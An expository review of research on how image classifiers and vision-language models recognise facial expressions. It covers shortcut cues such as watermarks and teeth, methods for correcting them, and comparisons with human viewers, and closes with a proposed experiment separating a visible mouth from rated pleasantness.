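They planted a cue to see whether the search would find it. They added a watermark to the lower right corner of each celebrity portrait, making it bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to tell smiling from unsmiling faces. The 800 training pictures included only eight smiling faces with a faint watermark and eight unsmiling faces with a bold one. The network was 94% accurate on held-back pictures with the same imbalance. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations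 of expression and watermark, its accuracy averaged 51.3%, barely better than guessing, and was 7.3% on the worst combination.

Starting from an unsmiling face, the search produced two kinds of picture that the network labelled "smiling". True counterfactuals changed the mouth into a smile, while false ones kept the mouth the same and made the watermark bolder. The false ones are direct evidence of a shortcut, because the label changed while the expression did not. The search makes several counterfactuals for each face and prevents later ones from reusing an earlier change, so it is less likely to find only the easiest cue.

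A classifier's reliance on teeth would be harder to expose in this way. A bold watermark is plainly not part of a smile, but teeth can be, so a picture with added teeth may be a true counterfactual, a false one or something in between. The program also tends to produce realistic faces. If it has learned that teeth and upturned lips go together, it may add both even when adding teeth alone would have changed the classifier's output.

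Delzer and Bender also tried to detect the shortcut from attribution maps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes a map for every picture and groups similar maps, on the assumption that each group reflects a different decision strategy. They wanted to find the 20 pictures among 1,000 in which the watermark and the smile disagreed. The group sizes and error rates they report imply that SpRAy found 13 of the 20 and wrongly picked out 29 others. Even for this result, people had to draw the boundaries between groups by hand, because automatic grouping almost never worked. When the researchers distributed the watermark differently, they got no usable result for smiling. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found it.

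### Retraining against the planted cue

If a network depends on a cue, training that breaks the link between cue and label should raise its accuracy on faces where the cue points to the wrong label. Delzer and Bender compared five such methods, including Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, here on 32 pictures with equal numbers from each combination of cue and label. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever combination has the largest errors. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the watermark and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to changes along that direction.

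Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses the false counterfactuals as new training pictures. When the search strengthens the watermark on an unsmiling face until the classifier labels it "smiling", a "teacher" checks the picture and finds no smile. The picture then joins the training set with the label "not smiling", which adds an example of the rare combination of a strong watermark and no smile.

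The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. In the second version of the data, 50% of unsmiling faces and 2% of smiling faces had a bold watermark, so the watermark was associated with not smiling.

| Training | Average, first version | Worst combination, first version | Average, second version | Worst combination, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.3% | 7.3% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
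| Deep Feature Reweighting | 57.5% | 34.1% | 58.2% | 1.5% |
| Group DRO | 56.3% | 4.8% | 64.0% | 42.7% |
| P-ClArC | 65.9% | 27.6% | 65.6% | 14.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7% | 32.6% | 80.5% | 65.4% |
| CFKD | 79.6% | 51.2% | 86.6% | 84.4% |

After CFKD, the network's accuracy on its worst combination of watermark and smile was 84.4% in the second version but only 51.2% in the first, about what guessing would achieve. Its accuracy on faces where watermark and smile disagreed was therefore at least that high in each version. CFKD greatly reduced the network's reliance on the watermark but may not have removed it.

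The other four methods require information about which pictures contain the misleading cue, and the figures above were obtained with perfect information. With SpRAy's imperfect groups in the first version, RR-ClArC's average fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, while Group DRO's rose from 56.3% to 59.6%. Delzer and Bender attribute such changes partly to the pictures used to choose the best model, which included only two from each rare combination.

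CFKD had a different kind of advantage, because its teacher was a second network already trained on data in which the watermark did not predict smiling. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested a human teacher in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, but on pictures of coloured squares. Human feedback improved the network, while random answers reduced its accuracy to chance, so the gain came from the teacher's judgement and not just from extra pictures. Their result for smiling, a rise from 51.3% to 79.6%, is identical to the one in the later study. Both studies come from the same research group, so the later figure is not independent confirmation.

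Bender and colleagues achieved some of the improvement on smiling faces without a teacher. They varied the training pictures with a diffusion model, without using the network's mistakes, and average accuracy rose to 63.1%, a gain of about 12 points compared with 28 for CFKD. Results also depended on the search program. Two alternatives brought the average to only about 61% and 62%, while a third reached 79.4% on smiling but made no difference on squares or tissue images.

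The same method could be useful for teeth because it can supply images of combinations that are rare in a dataset, such as closed-lip smiles labelled "happy" and toothy frightened faces labelled "fear". CFKD still worked when the cue and the label always occurred together, a case the other methods tested could not handle. But a teacher network trained on ordinary labels might also rely on teeth and accept images it should reject, so people would have to check them.

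A classifier should ignore a watermark when judging whether a face looks happy, but it shouldn't ignore teeth entirely, because visible teeth can make a smile look more pleasant. Training that removed all response to teeth would remove some affective content along with the shortcut.

### Intervening on action units instead of pixels

Two recent methods make the change inside the network, after it has converted the picture into action units. In *CausalAffect*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) call image editing resource-intensive and too coarse for this purpose. Their network computes a separate list of numbers for each action unit, and they train it to limit overlap between the lists and to keep out information about age, sex or identity. The network then learns a graph, a set of arrows from action units to each other and to expressions, each with a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight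 means that the action unit supports the expression, and a negative weight means that it counts against the expression. For example, pulled-up lip corners reduce the evidence for disgust.

Negative weights matter for a smile with angry eyes because an arrow from the lowered brow to happiness could subtract from the smile's contribution. To help the graph reflect causes rather than coincidences, Hu and colleagues disturb the numbers for individual units during training and compare the results with undisturbed ones. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods across six benchmarks of action units and expressions. Higher accuracy does not establish that the arrows are causal, because a coincidence that holds in both the training and test pictures would also raise it.

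Huynh and colleagues measured more directly whether a network follows its graph. Their system predicts the expression from estimated action units, and the intervention sets one estimate to zero. Let y be the score for an expression before the intervention and y₋ₖ the score after removing unit k. Training adds one of two penalties:

if the graph links unit k to the expression: max(0, γ − p (y − y₋ₖ))

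if it does not: (y − y₋ₖ)²

Here p is 1 for a unit that supports the expression and −1 for one that counts against it, and γ is the smallest change that avoids a penalty. If γ were 1 and removing the smile lowered the happiness score by 0.6, the penalty would be 0.4. Removing a unit should thus change the score only if that unit is linked to the expression.

The two measures of faithfulness match the penalties. Sensitivity is the share of cases in which removing a linked unit moves the score in the right direction, and invariance is the share in which removing an unlinked unit barely moves it. For pain, the researchers took the graph from an established formula:

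pain = unit 4 + the larger of 6 and 7 + the larger of 9 and 10 + unit 43

The penalties raised sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.59 and invariance from 0.61 to 0.91 on video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain. Detection became slightly worse, as the chance that the system would rank a painful frame above a painless one fell from 0.83 to 0.79.

For emotions, Huynh and colleagues trained the system on AffectNet images and tested it on Aff-Wild2. They compared a graph learned from automatic annotations with standard descriptions of each expression, and also shuffled the learned graph. The second column of the table shows what share of the units linked to an expression the system used. For the shuffled graph, it shows agreement with the unshuffled graph. The third column shows what share of the units the system used were present in the face.

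| Graph used in training | Linked units that the system used | Used units that were present | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 0.50 | 0.27 | 27.8% |
| Learned graph | 0.84 | 0.24 | 36.8% |
| Shuffled graph | 0.44 | 0.18 | 39.1% |
| Standard descriptions | 0.74 | 0.59 | 34.4% |

The system with the shuffled graph followed that graph closely, with an agreement of 0.71, and labelled at least as many faces correctly as the others. A system can therefore follow a wrong account of expressions without its accuracy revealing the error. The rise from 0.24 to 0.59 in the third column overstates the benefit of the penalties, because the figure was already 0.50 with the standard descriptions and no penalties. All the systems were weak classifiers, and the averages come from only three training runs.

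Both methods test whether action units are consistent with labels, as does Chen and Joo's correction for differences between women and men. Neither tests saliency against valence. Training with the standard descriptions comes closest to addressing the question about mouths. Those descriptions link happiness only to units 6 and 12, so training penalizes the system if removing unit 26, the dropped jaw, changes its happiness score. But a toothy mouth could still distort the network's earlier estimates of the units from pixels. If bright teeth raise its estimate of unit 12, setting that estimate to zero will lower the happiness score, and the system will look faithful. Huynh and colleagues leave edits to the pixels themselves for future work.

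### The missing experiment

None of these five studies edits teeth or mouth opening while holding rated valence fixed, and although Del Líbano and colleagues gave blended faces to FACET, every one of those faces had an open smile. The missing experiment would combine both kinds of edit on the same people. It needs six versions of each face:

- a closed smile with happy eyes
- an open smile with happy eyes
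- the same open smile with dimmer teeth
- the same open smile with angry eyes
- closed-mouth anger
- anger with bared teeth

Each edit should change only the mouth or only the eyes, with the original pixels restored everywhere else. The teeth must be dimmed only mildly, because grey teeth can look unhealthy and make the smile less pleasant. The snarl and the angry-eyed smile should show about the same area of teeth, and the mouth should be equally conspicuous in both according to at least two saliency algorithms. Redrawing each version in the editing program without changing it would measure the program's own effect.

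People would rate every version for valence, arousal, intensity and how natural it looks, with each rater seeing only one version of a given person. About 36 raters per version would be reasonable, since their average valence rating would have a standard error of 0.25 if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a nine-point scale. One group of raters should select the pairs that match in valence, and a new group should confirm the match, because some pairs will match in the first group only by luck. Another group should choose an emotion label for each face, to show whether a classifier's response to teeth merely reproduces the habits of human annotators.

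The table gives the predicted change in the classifier's "happy" score under four hypotheses about what it uses. Valence stays the same in every comparison except the one that changes the eyes.

| Edit | Conspicuous mouth | Visible teeth, however bright | Smile shape | Affective content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the teeth in an open smile | falls | no change | no change | no change |
| Open a closed smile to show teeth | rises | rises | no change | no change |
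| Bare the teeth in an angry face | rises | rises | no change | no change |
| Change happy eyes to angry above an open smile | no change | no change | no change | falls |
| Turn a snarl into a smile under angry eyes | no change | no change | rises | no change |

Exact matches in valence will be rare for the snarl and the angry-eyed smile, and perhaps for closed and open smiles. Researchers could keep the imperfect pairs and estimate the effect at equal valence with a regression:

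change in score = a + b × (change in rated valence) + error

The constant a is the expected change for a pair that raters find equally pleasant. Errors in the ratings would make b too small and leave part of valence's effect in a, which is another reason to use many raters.

A real classifier will probably fit more than one column. If opening a smile raises its "happy" score by 15 points and dimming the teeth then lowers it by 10, most of the teeth's effect comes from their conspicuousness. If baring the teeth raises the score for smiles but not for angry faces, the classifier uses teeth only in combination with the shape of the mouth, which is a much less serious shortcut than treating any bright mouth as happy.

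## People and machines tested on the same faces

The missing experiment would have people and a classifier judge the same edited faces. Researchers have compared the two on ordinary posed photographs since the 1990s, and one of the early comparisons still provides some of the main evidence for the claim that a system can name expressions without registering affect.

### A network with no measure of pleasantness

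Dailey, Cottrell and colleagues, in *EMPATH* (2002), trained their three-stage network on Ekman and Friesen's photographs, in which 14 actors pose six expressions. The first stage measures how strongly edges of eight orientations and five sizes appear at each of 1,015 points on the face. It does this with edge-detecting Gabor filters, which produce 40,600 numbers per photograph. Principal component analysis then finds the combinations of these numbers that vary most from face to face and keeps 50 of them. The last stage multiplies each of the 50 values pⱼ by a weight wᵢⱼ for emotion i, adds up the products and turns the six totals into probabilities that sum to 1:

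oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ

yᵢ = exp(oᵢ) ÷ Σₖ exp(oₖ)

No step represents how pleasant or tense a face looks. Each training label also named only one expression. If 90% of viewers had called a face happy and 10% surprised, the label was just "happy", so nothing in training showed which expressions people confuse.

Dailey and colleagues trained 182 versions of the network and tested each on an actor who did not appear in its training photographs. The table compares the average results with the share of viewers who chose the intended label for the same photographs.

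| Expression | People | Network | Network minus people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 98.7% | 100.0% | +1.3 |
| Surprise | 92.4% | 100.0% | +7.6 |
| Disgust | 92.3% | 100.0% | +7.7 |
| Sadness | 89.2% | 83.3% | −5.9 |
| Anger | 88.9% | 89.1% | +0.2 |
| Fear | 87.7% | 67.2% | −20.5 |
| Average | 91.6% | 90.0% | −1.6 |

The network's average accuracy was close to people's, but it was 20 points worse on fear. It scored 100% on happy faces and two other expressions, whereas people recognised happy faces 6 points better than any other expression. Apart from that three-way tie, the order of difficulty was the same for both, except that anger and sadness were swapped. Ekman and Friesen had kept a photograph only if at least 70% of viewers agreed on its expression. That rule removed the faces that confused people most, but not necessarily those a network would misclassify, so it may explain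 part of the gap on fear.

The network tended to confuse the same expressions that people did. Across all pairs of expressions, its error rates and theirs had a correlation of .66. Dailey and colleagues also used multidimensional scaling, which places photographs on a plane so that those with similar patterns of answers lie close together. The six emotions formed a ring in the same order for people and the network. Six items can form a ring in 60 orders, so the probability of a match by chance is 1 in 60.

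They then tested thirteen of the networks on morphs, computer-made images that change gradually from one of an actor's expressions to another. The human answers came from an earlier experiment by Young and colleagues. Both people and networks switched abruptly from one label to the other along most sequences, and their answers correlated at .94. People also tell neighbouring morphs apart better near such a switch. Psychologists usually explain this by the influence of category labels on perception. Differences between the network's 50 values matched this human pattern better (.65) than differences between its six final probabilities (.41), so the effect could arise before any label is involved.

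Dailey and colleagues recount that in experiments by Calder and colleagues, morphing between a face with visible teeth and one without turned the teeth grey, which helped viewers tell the images apart. A network could use the same cue, so agreement between people and a network on morphs may reflect a shared response to grey teeth as well as to expression.

### Why a good match does not settle how people do it

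Dailey and colleagues say their model is sufficient to explain many human results, but they don't claim to have proved that any particular part of it is necessary. They predicted that other classifiers would also explain these results, including support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between examples. *Human and computer recognition of facial expressions of emotion* (Susskind, Littlewort and colleagues, 2006) compared a support vector machine with people. According to Calvo and Nummenmaa, it had difficulty with fear, as the EMPATH network did, and produced a similar ring of emotions. It scored 100% on happy faces, but also on surprised and sad ones, so it did not reproduce the human advantage for happy faces either.

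Purely visual programs differ in which expressions they classify poorly. Dailey and colleagues mention a model by Calder and colleagues that used the positions of facial features and the brightness of the skin, also reduced by principal component analysis. On Ekman and Friesen's photographs, it was 97% accurate on fear, its second-best expression, and 72% accurate on sadness and disgust. Its training set included other photographs of the actor in the test picture, which may have made the task easier. Its confusions matched people's less closely than the EMPATH network's did (.50 compared with .69 on the same human data). Still, its accuracy on fear weakens Dailey and colleagues' claim that fear is inherently hard to distinguish from the other expressions, because the difficulty depends partly on how a program encodes the face.

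A more basic reason a match cannot show that people ignore affect is that people supplied the training labels. If viewers had called certain faces happy because those faces looked pleasant, a network could learn which visual patterns go with that judgement and reproduce it without representing pleasantness. The network's success would therefore look the same whether or not the viewers had used affect.

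The match is also not evidence for visual saliency. The network's first stage measures edges, like the orientation channel of a saliency algorithm, but does not compare each region with its surroundings. When Dailey and colleagues reconstructed the image that would most excite each output, the one for fear had raised eyebrows and eyelids and, to a lesser extent, parted lips. These features are diagnostic of fear whether or not they stand out. The photographs were also ordinary posed faces, in which the mouth and eyes agree, so a network that relied on the smile alone would still have classified happy faces correctly.

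### Blended smiles given to viewers and to FACET

The comparison by Del Líbano and colleagues comes closest to testing whether FACET relies on the mouth more than people do. They showed smiles with increasingly unhappy eyes to both human viewers and FACET. Viewers were better than FACET at distinguishing these blends from genuinely happy faces. This could be because FACET gives the mouth more weight relative to the eyes, or because it measures the eyes less precisely.

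They also found that valence ratings best predicted the viewers' answers, while action units best predicted FACET's. But the valence ratings came from people and the action-unit scores came from FACET, so each set of answers was best predicted by a measure from the same source. An error FACET made in detecting a smile or a frown, for example, could affect both its action-unit scores and its score for joy. The result therefore does not establish that people read affect while the program reads features. A fairer test would use action units coded by human experts, which would not depend on FACET's errors or on the impressions of the people who rated valence.

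### Expert raters and vision-language models

For vision-language models, Hallmen and colleagues used a human standard that allows for disagreement. They asked whether a model's ratings agreed with one expert's as well as another expert's did. Their measure, weighted kappa, penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

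Agreement between two experts was 0.468 on the five most reliable emotions but only 0.202 across all 40. For one portrait, an expert gave relief the maximum rating of 7 while two others marked it as absent, so no model could match all three.

The models fell short of this standard or exceeded it depending on how researchers obtained the answer. Hallmen and colleagues separated the steps on a subset of 500 portraits. The score for the written list is calculated from the difference they report.

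| Source of the ratings | Average agreement with an expert |
|---|---|
| Model: one written list of emotions with ratings | 0.413 |
| Model: a written digit from 0 to 7, one emotion at a time | 0.472 |
| Model: the average digit, weighted by the model's probabilities | 0.521 |
| Model: the probability of "yes", one emotion at a time | 0.527 |
| Another expert | 0.454 |

About half of the improvement came from asking about each emotion separately, and the rest from using probabilities instead of the written answer. When the researchers reduced the probabilities on all 2,500 portraits to yes-or-no answers, agreement fell to 0.362, below the 0.425 for written lists, because yes-or-no answers do not show how intense an emotion looks.

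On the full set, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. However, a single expert is a lenient standard because each person's ratings have quirks. The average of three experts agreed with the fourth at 0.563, while the models averaged 0.543 under the same conditions. Only one model did significantly better than the three experts, and six did significantly worse.

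The result also depends on how Hallmen and colleagues converted each model's probabilities to the experts' scale. They matched them by rank, so the portraits a model scored highest received the highest ratings that experts gave. They fitted this conversion on half of the portraits and tested it on the other half. Without the conversion, agreement was 0.415, and only two models were significantly better than a second expert. The models thus ranked the portraits much as experts did, but a sample of human ratings was needed to put their scores on the experts' scale.

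These scores could be high even if the models relied heavily on smiles. The five emotions were elation, amusement, thankfulness, surprise and anger. The first three are pleasant, and people often show them by smiling, so a model that mainly detected smiles could agree well with experts on them. Anger was the only emotion on which the models averaged below the experts, at 0.458 compared with 0.468. This is at most a hint that the models relied on smiles, because the difference is tiny and the portraits were not designed to separate smiles from pleasantness.

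Hallmen and colleagues tested their models on 2,052 real photographs of 171 people posing six expressions. Using probabilities raised average accuracy by 3 percentage points, but lowered it by about 2 when they left out the neutral faces. The collection provides no individual ratings, so the claim that these models agree with an expert as closely as another expert does is based on computer-generated portraits.

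### Rare emotions and shuffled videos

Results from video are less favourable. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models and classifiers on two balanced sets of videos, one covering eleven emotions and the other seven. They compared the answers with existing labels and did not test human viewers. With eleven emotions, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 39% of the videos correctly and HiCMAE, a specialised classifier, labelled 44% correctly. With seven, Gemini was slightly ahead, at 63% to 62%. These results do not fully support the paper's claim that even the most sophisticated vision-language models struggle to outperform specialised classifiers.

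Gemini recognized happiness much better than disappointment, with F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.26. The researchers attribute part of the problem to the rarity of some emotions in training data. Because Gemini's training data isn't public, they used the frequency of each emotion word in English books as a substitute, and it correlated with Gemini's scores at .79. With only eleven emotions, many explanations would fit that correlation. For example, Gemini may recognize happiness well because few other expressions share its smile, rather than because the word is common.

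Agarwal and colleagues also cite the direction of the errors as evidence that the training data is responsible. Models often called disappointed faces sad but almost never called sad faces disappointed, and the researchers argue that similarity alone would produce equal errors in both directions. But human errors are not equal in both directions either. In a study that Calvo and Nummenmaa review, viewers called 29% of closed-mouth fearful faces surprised but only 18% of closed-mouth surprised faces fearful. Retraining models on equal numbers of each emotion was a better test. It made their answers more evenly spread and improved results on rare emotions, which does point to the training data.

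The models also made little use of how expressions change over time. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the frames of each video, HiCMAE's recall on the eleven emotions fell from 44% to 38%, while Gemini's stayed at about 38%. Calvo and Nummenmaa report that movement helps people mainly with weak, subtle or degraded expressions, and that the order of difficulty among the six basic expressions is similar for moving and still faces.

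In video, missing a smile can be as much of a problem as giving it too much weight. In one example, the models labelled a happy person sad, neutral or disgusted because they overlooked a brief smile. A vision-language model typically receives only a few frames, so a smile that falls between them cannot affect its answer. Agarwal and colleagues had models describe the missing frames in words and used the descriptions as extra input. This raised the F1 score of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.245 to 0.273 on eleven emotions and from 0.455 to 0.482 on seven.

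### When a strong expression outweighs the situation

All the tests so far gave people and machines only a face. In daily life, viewers usually know something about what has just happened. In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, Han and Gratch (2025) studied what viewers do when the face and the situation suggest different emotions. They used 100 seven-second videos of people learning the result of a game for lottery tickets, in which each player chose to share a pot or try to steal it.

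Han and Gratch asked 141 people to rate valence and emotion, with 20 ratings per video in each of three conditions. Some saw only the face, some read only a description of the game and its result, and some had both. Han and Gratch then checked whether judgements based on both were closer to the face-only or the situation-only judgements. For the most expressive third of the videos, 82% were closer to the face-only judgements. For the least expressive third, the face and the situation had about equal influence.

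They use "salience" to mean how much the face moves, not how much it stands out in an image. They measured it by combining action units, gaze, head movement and the motion of points on the face, so a large smile would score highly whether or not it showed teeth. The result is therefore not evidence about visual saliency, but it shows that people may set aside relevant information when an expression is strong. If a player who has just lost gives a broad, polite smile, many viewers will probably still judge the player by the smile.

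Han and Gratch started from a standard model of how people combine the two sources. The probability of emotion e, given face f and context c, is

P(e | c, f) ∝ P(e | f) × P(e | c) ÷ P(e)

They added a weight w, which rises from 0.5 for the least expressive face to 1 for the most expressive:

P(e | c, f) ∝ P(e | f)^w × P(e | c)^(1−w) ÷ P(e)

Suppose pleasant and unpleasant are the only possibilities and are equally common. The face alone suggests an 80% chance of "pleasant", and the situation alone suggests 20%. The original formula gives 50%. The new formula gives 67% with a weight of 0.75 and 80% with a weight of 1.

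When both inputs came from human ratings, the change raised the correlation between predicted and actual valence from .743 to .870. Besides shifting weight toward the face, the new formula makes predictions less extreme, which may account for some of the improvement. If the face and the situation each suggest an 80% chance of "pleasant", the original formula gives 94%, while the new one gives 80% whatever the weight. Using the same weight for every video would show how much expressiveness itself contributes.

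The change had mixed effects with machine ratings of the face. The valence correlation rose from .528 to .584 for one system, EmoNet, but fell from .653 to .620 for another, Blueskeye, although Blueskeye's average error also fell slightly.

Han and Gratch also gave GPT-4o-mini four frames from each video. Its valence scores correlated with people's judgements at .201 when it was given just the face. Adding the result of the game raised the correlation to .584. When the prompt also included the expressiveness score and an instruction to give expressive faces more weight, the correlation reached .680.

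This gain is promising, but 100 videos is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval around .584 runs from about .44 to .70, which includes .680. A test that paired the answers video by video could still find a reliable difference. The prompt also gave the model new information, because four still frames show little of how much a face moved. The model might have improved because it received the score, because it followed the instruction, or both. Testing a prompt with the score but no instruction would separate these explanations.

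### A valence score for striped patterns

Han and Gratch compared valence scores as well as emotion words. A model's valence scores can depend on a feature with no emotional meaning, even though they may seem closer to reading affect than a label such as "happy" does. Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026) show this in *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a network to predict how pleasant people rate scenes on a scale from 1 to 9, and its predictions correlated with human ratings at about .4. They then imitated a conditioning experiment by placing a small striped pattern in one corner of the image and an emotional photograph in another. They always paired stripes at 45 degrees with unpleasant photographs and stripes at 135 degrees with pleasant ones.

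Before this training, the network gave the two patterns nearly neutral scores of 5.37 and 5.48 when they appeared alone. Afterwards, it gave them 2.31 and 8.01. Scores for patterns with similar angles moved in the same direction, but less. When Leem and colleagues assigned the valence of the photographs at random, the network learned no such association.

People also learn to attach feelings to neutral patterns, which is why Leem and colleagues chose this design. A face classifier's valence score could become tied to teeth in the same way if toothy mouths accompany pleasant ratings in the training data. A high score therefore does not show that the network has used the expression as a whole.

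The network did not learn the association when the patterns differed in contrast (20% or 80%) instead of orientation. Contrast could still influence valence scores in face classifiers. Leem and colleagues used one type of network and trained it on scenes, and teeth differ from lips in shape and position as well as contrast.

### Comparing people and machines point by point

The table combines results from this comparison and the earlier experiments on faces. "Same stimuli" means researchers tested people and machines on the same images or videos, and "across studies" means the comparison is an inference from separate experiments.

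| Point of comparison | People | Machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the cue's effect | Adding a smile raised "happy" answers by 32 to 46 points | The best vision-language model's recall was 11 points lower without visible teeth | Across studies, with different measures |
| Use of the eyes to correct the smile | Distinguished blended smiles from happy ones better than FACET did | FACET was less sensitive to the difference | Same stimuli |
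| Upside-down faces | "Happy" answers fell from 96% to 85% for happy faces but hardly changed for blends | No result | Untested in these studies |
| Use of context | Relied more on the face when it was expressive | GPT-4o-mini matched people better when told to do the same | Same stimuli |
| Errors on posed photographs | Fear was hardest | Fear was hardest for the EMPATH network, with similar confusions | Same stimuli |
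| Errors on rare emotions | Confusions can run mostly in one direction | Rare emotions often received the label of a common one | Across studies |

The figures in the top row cannot show whether machines depend on the mouth more than people do, because they measure different things. The human figure is the effect of a whole smile on how often people answer "happy", while the machine figure is a difference in recall over seven emotions between two sets of photographs. A direct comparison would test machines on the faces from Calvo and colleagues' 2012 experiment. If a model called 90% of angry-eyed smiles happy and 1% of ordinary angry faces happy, the smile's effect would be 89 percentage points, compared with 32 in people. That model would mistake a smile for happiness far more often than people do, whereas an effect of 32 points would mean it made the mistake about as often.

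People also use the eyes to correct their reading of a smile over time, and they needed longer to reject an angry-eyed smile than an ordinary angry face. Dailey and colleagues used one minus their network's largest probability as a stand-in for response time, assuming that an uncertain network would be slow. This measure correlated at .68 with people's response times to morphs. Applied to blended smiles, it could show whether the faces that make people hesitate also make a classifier uncertain. It could not show whether the mouth had influenced the answer before the eyes did, because it is calculated only from the final output.

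Turning faces upside down would be an easy test, but a classifier trained only on upright faces may fail simply because inverted ones are unfamiliar. The EMPATH network, for example, measures edges at fixed points, so inverting a photograph puts the mouth where the eyes should be. Researchers could retrain a classifier on both upright and inverted faces, then check whether inversion still affects blended smiles more than ordinary happy faces.
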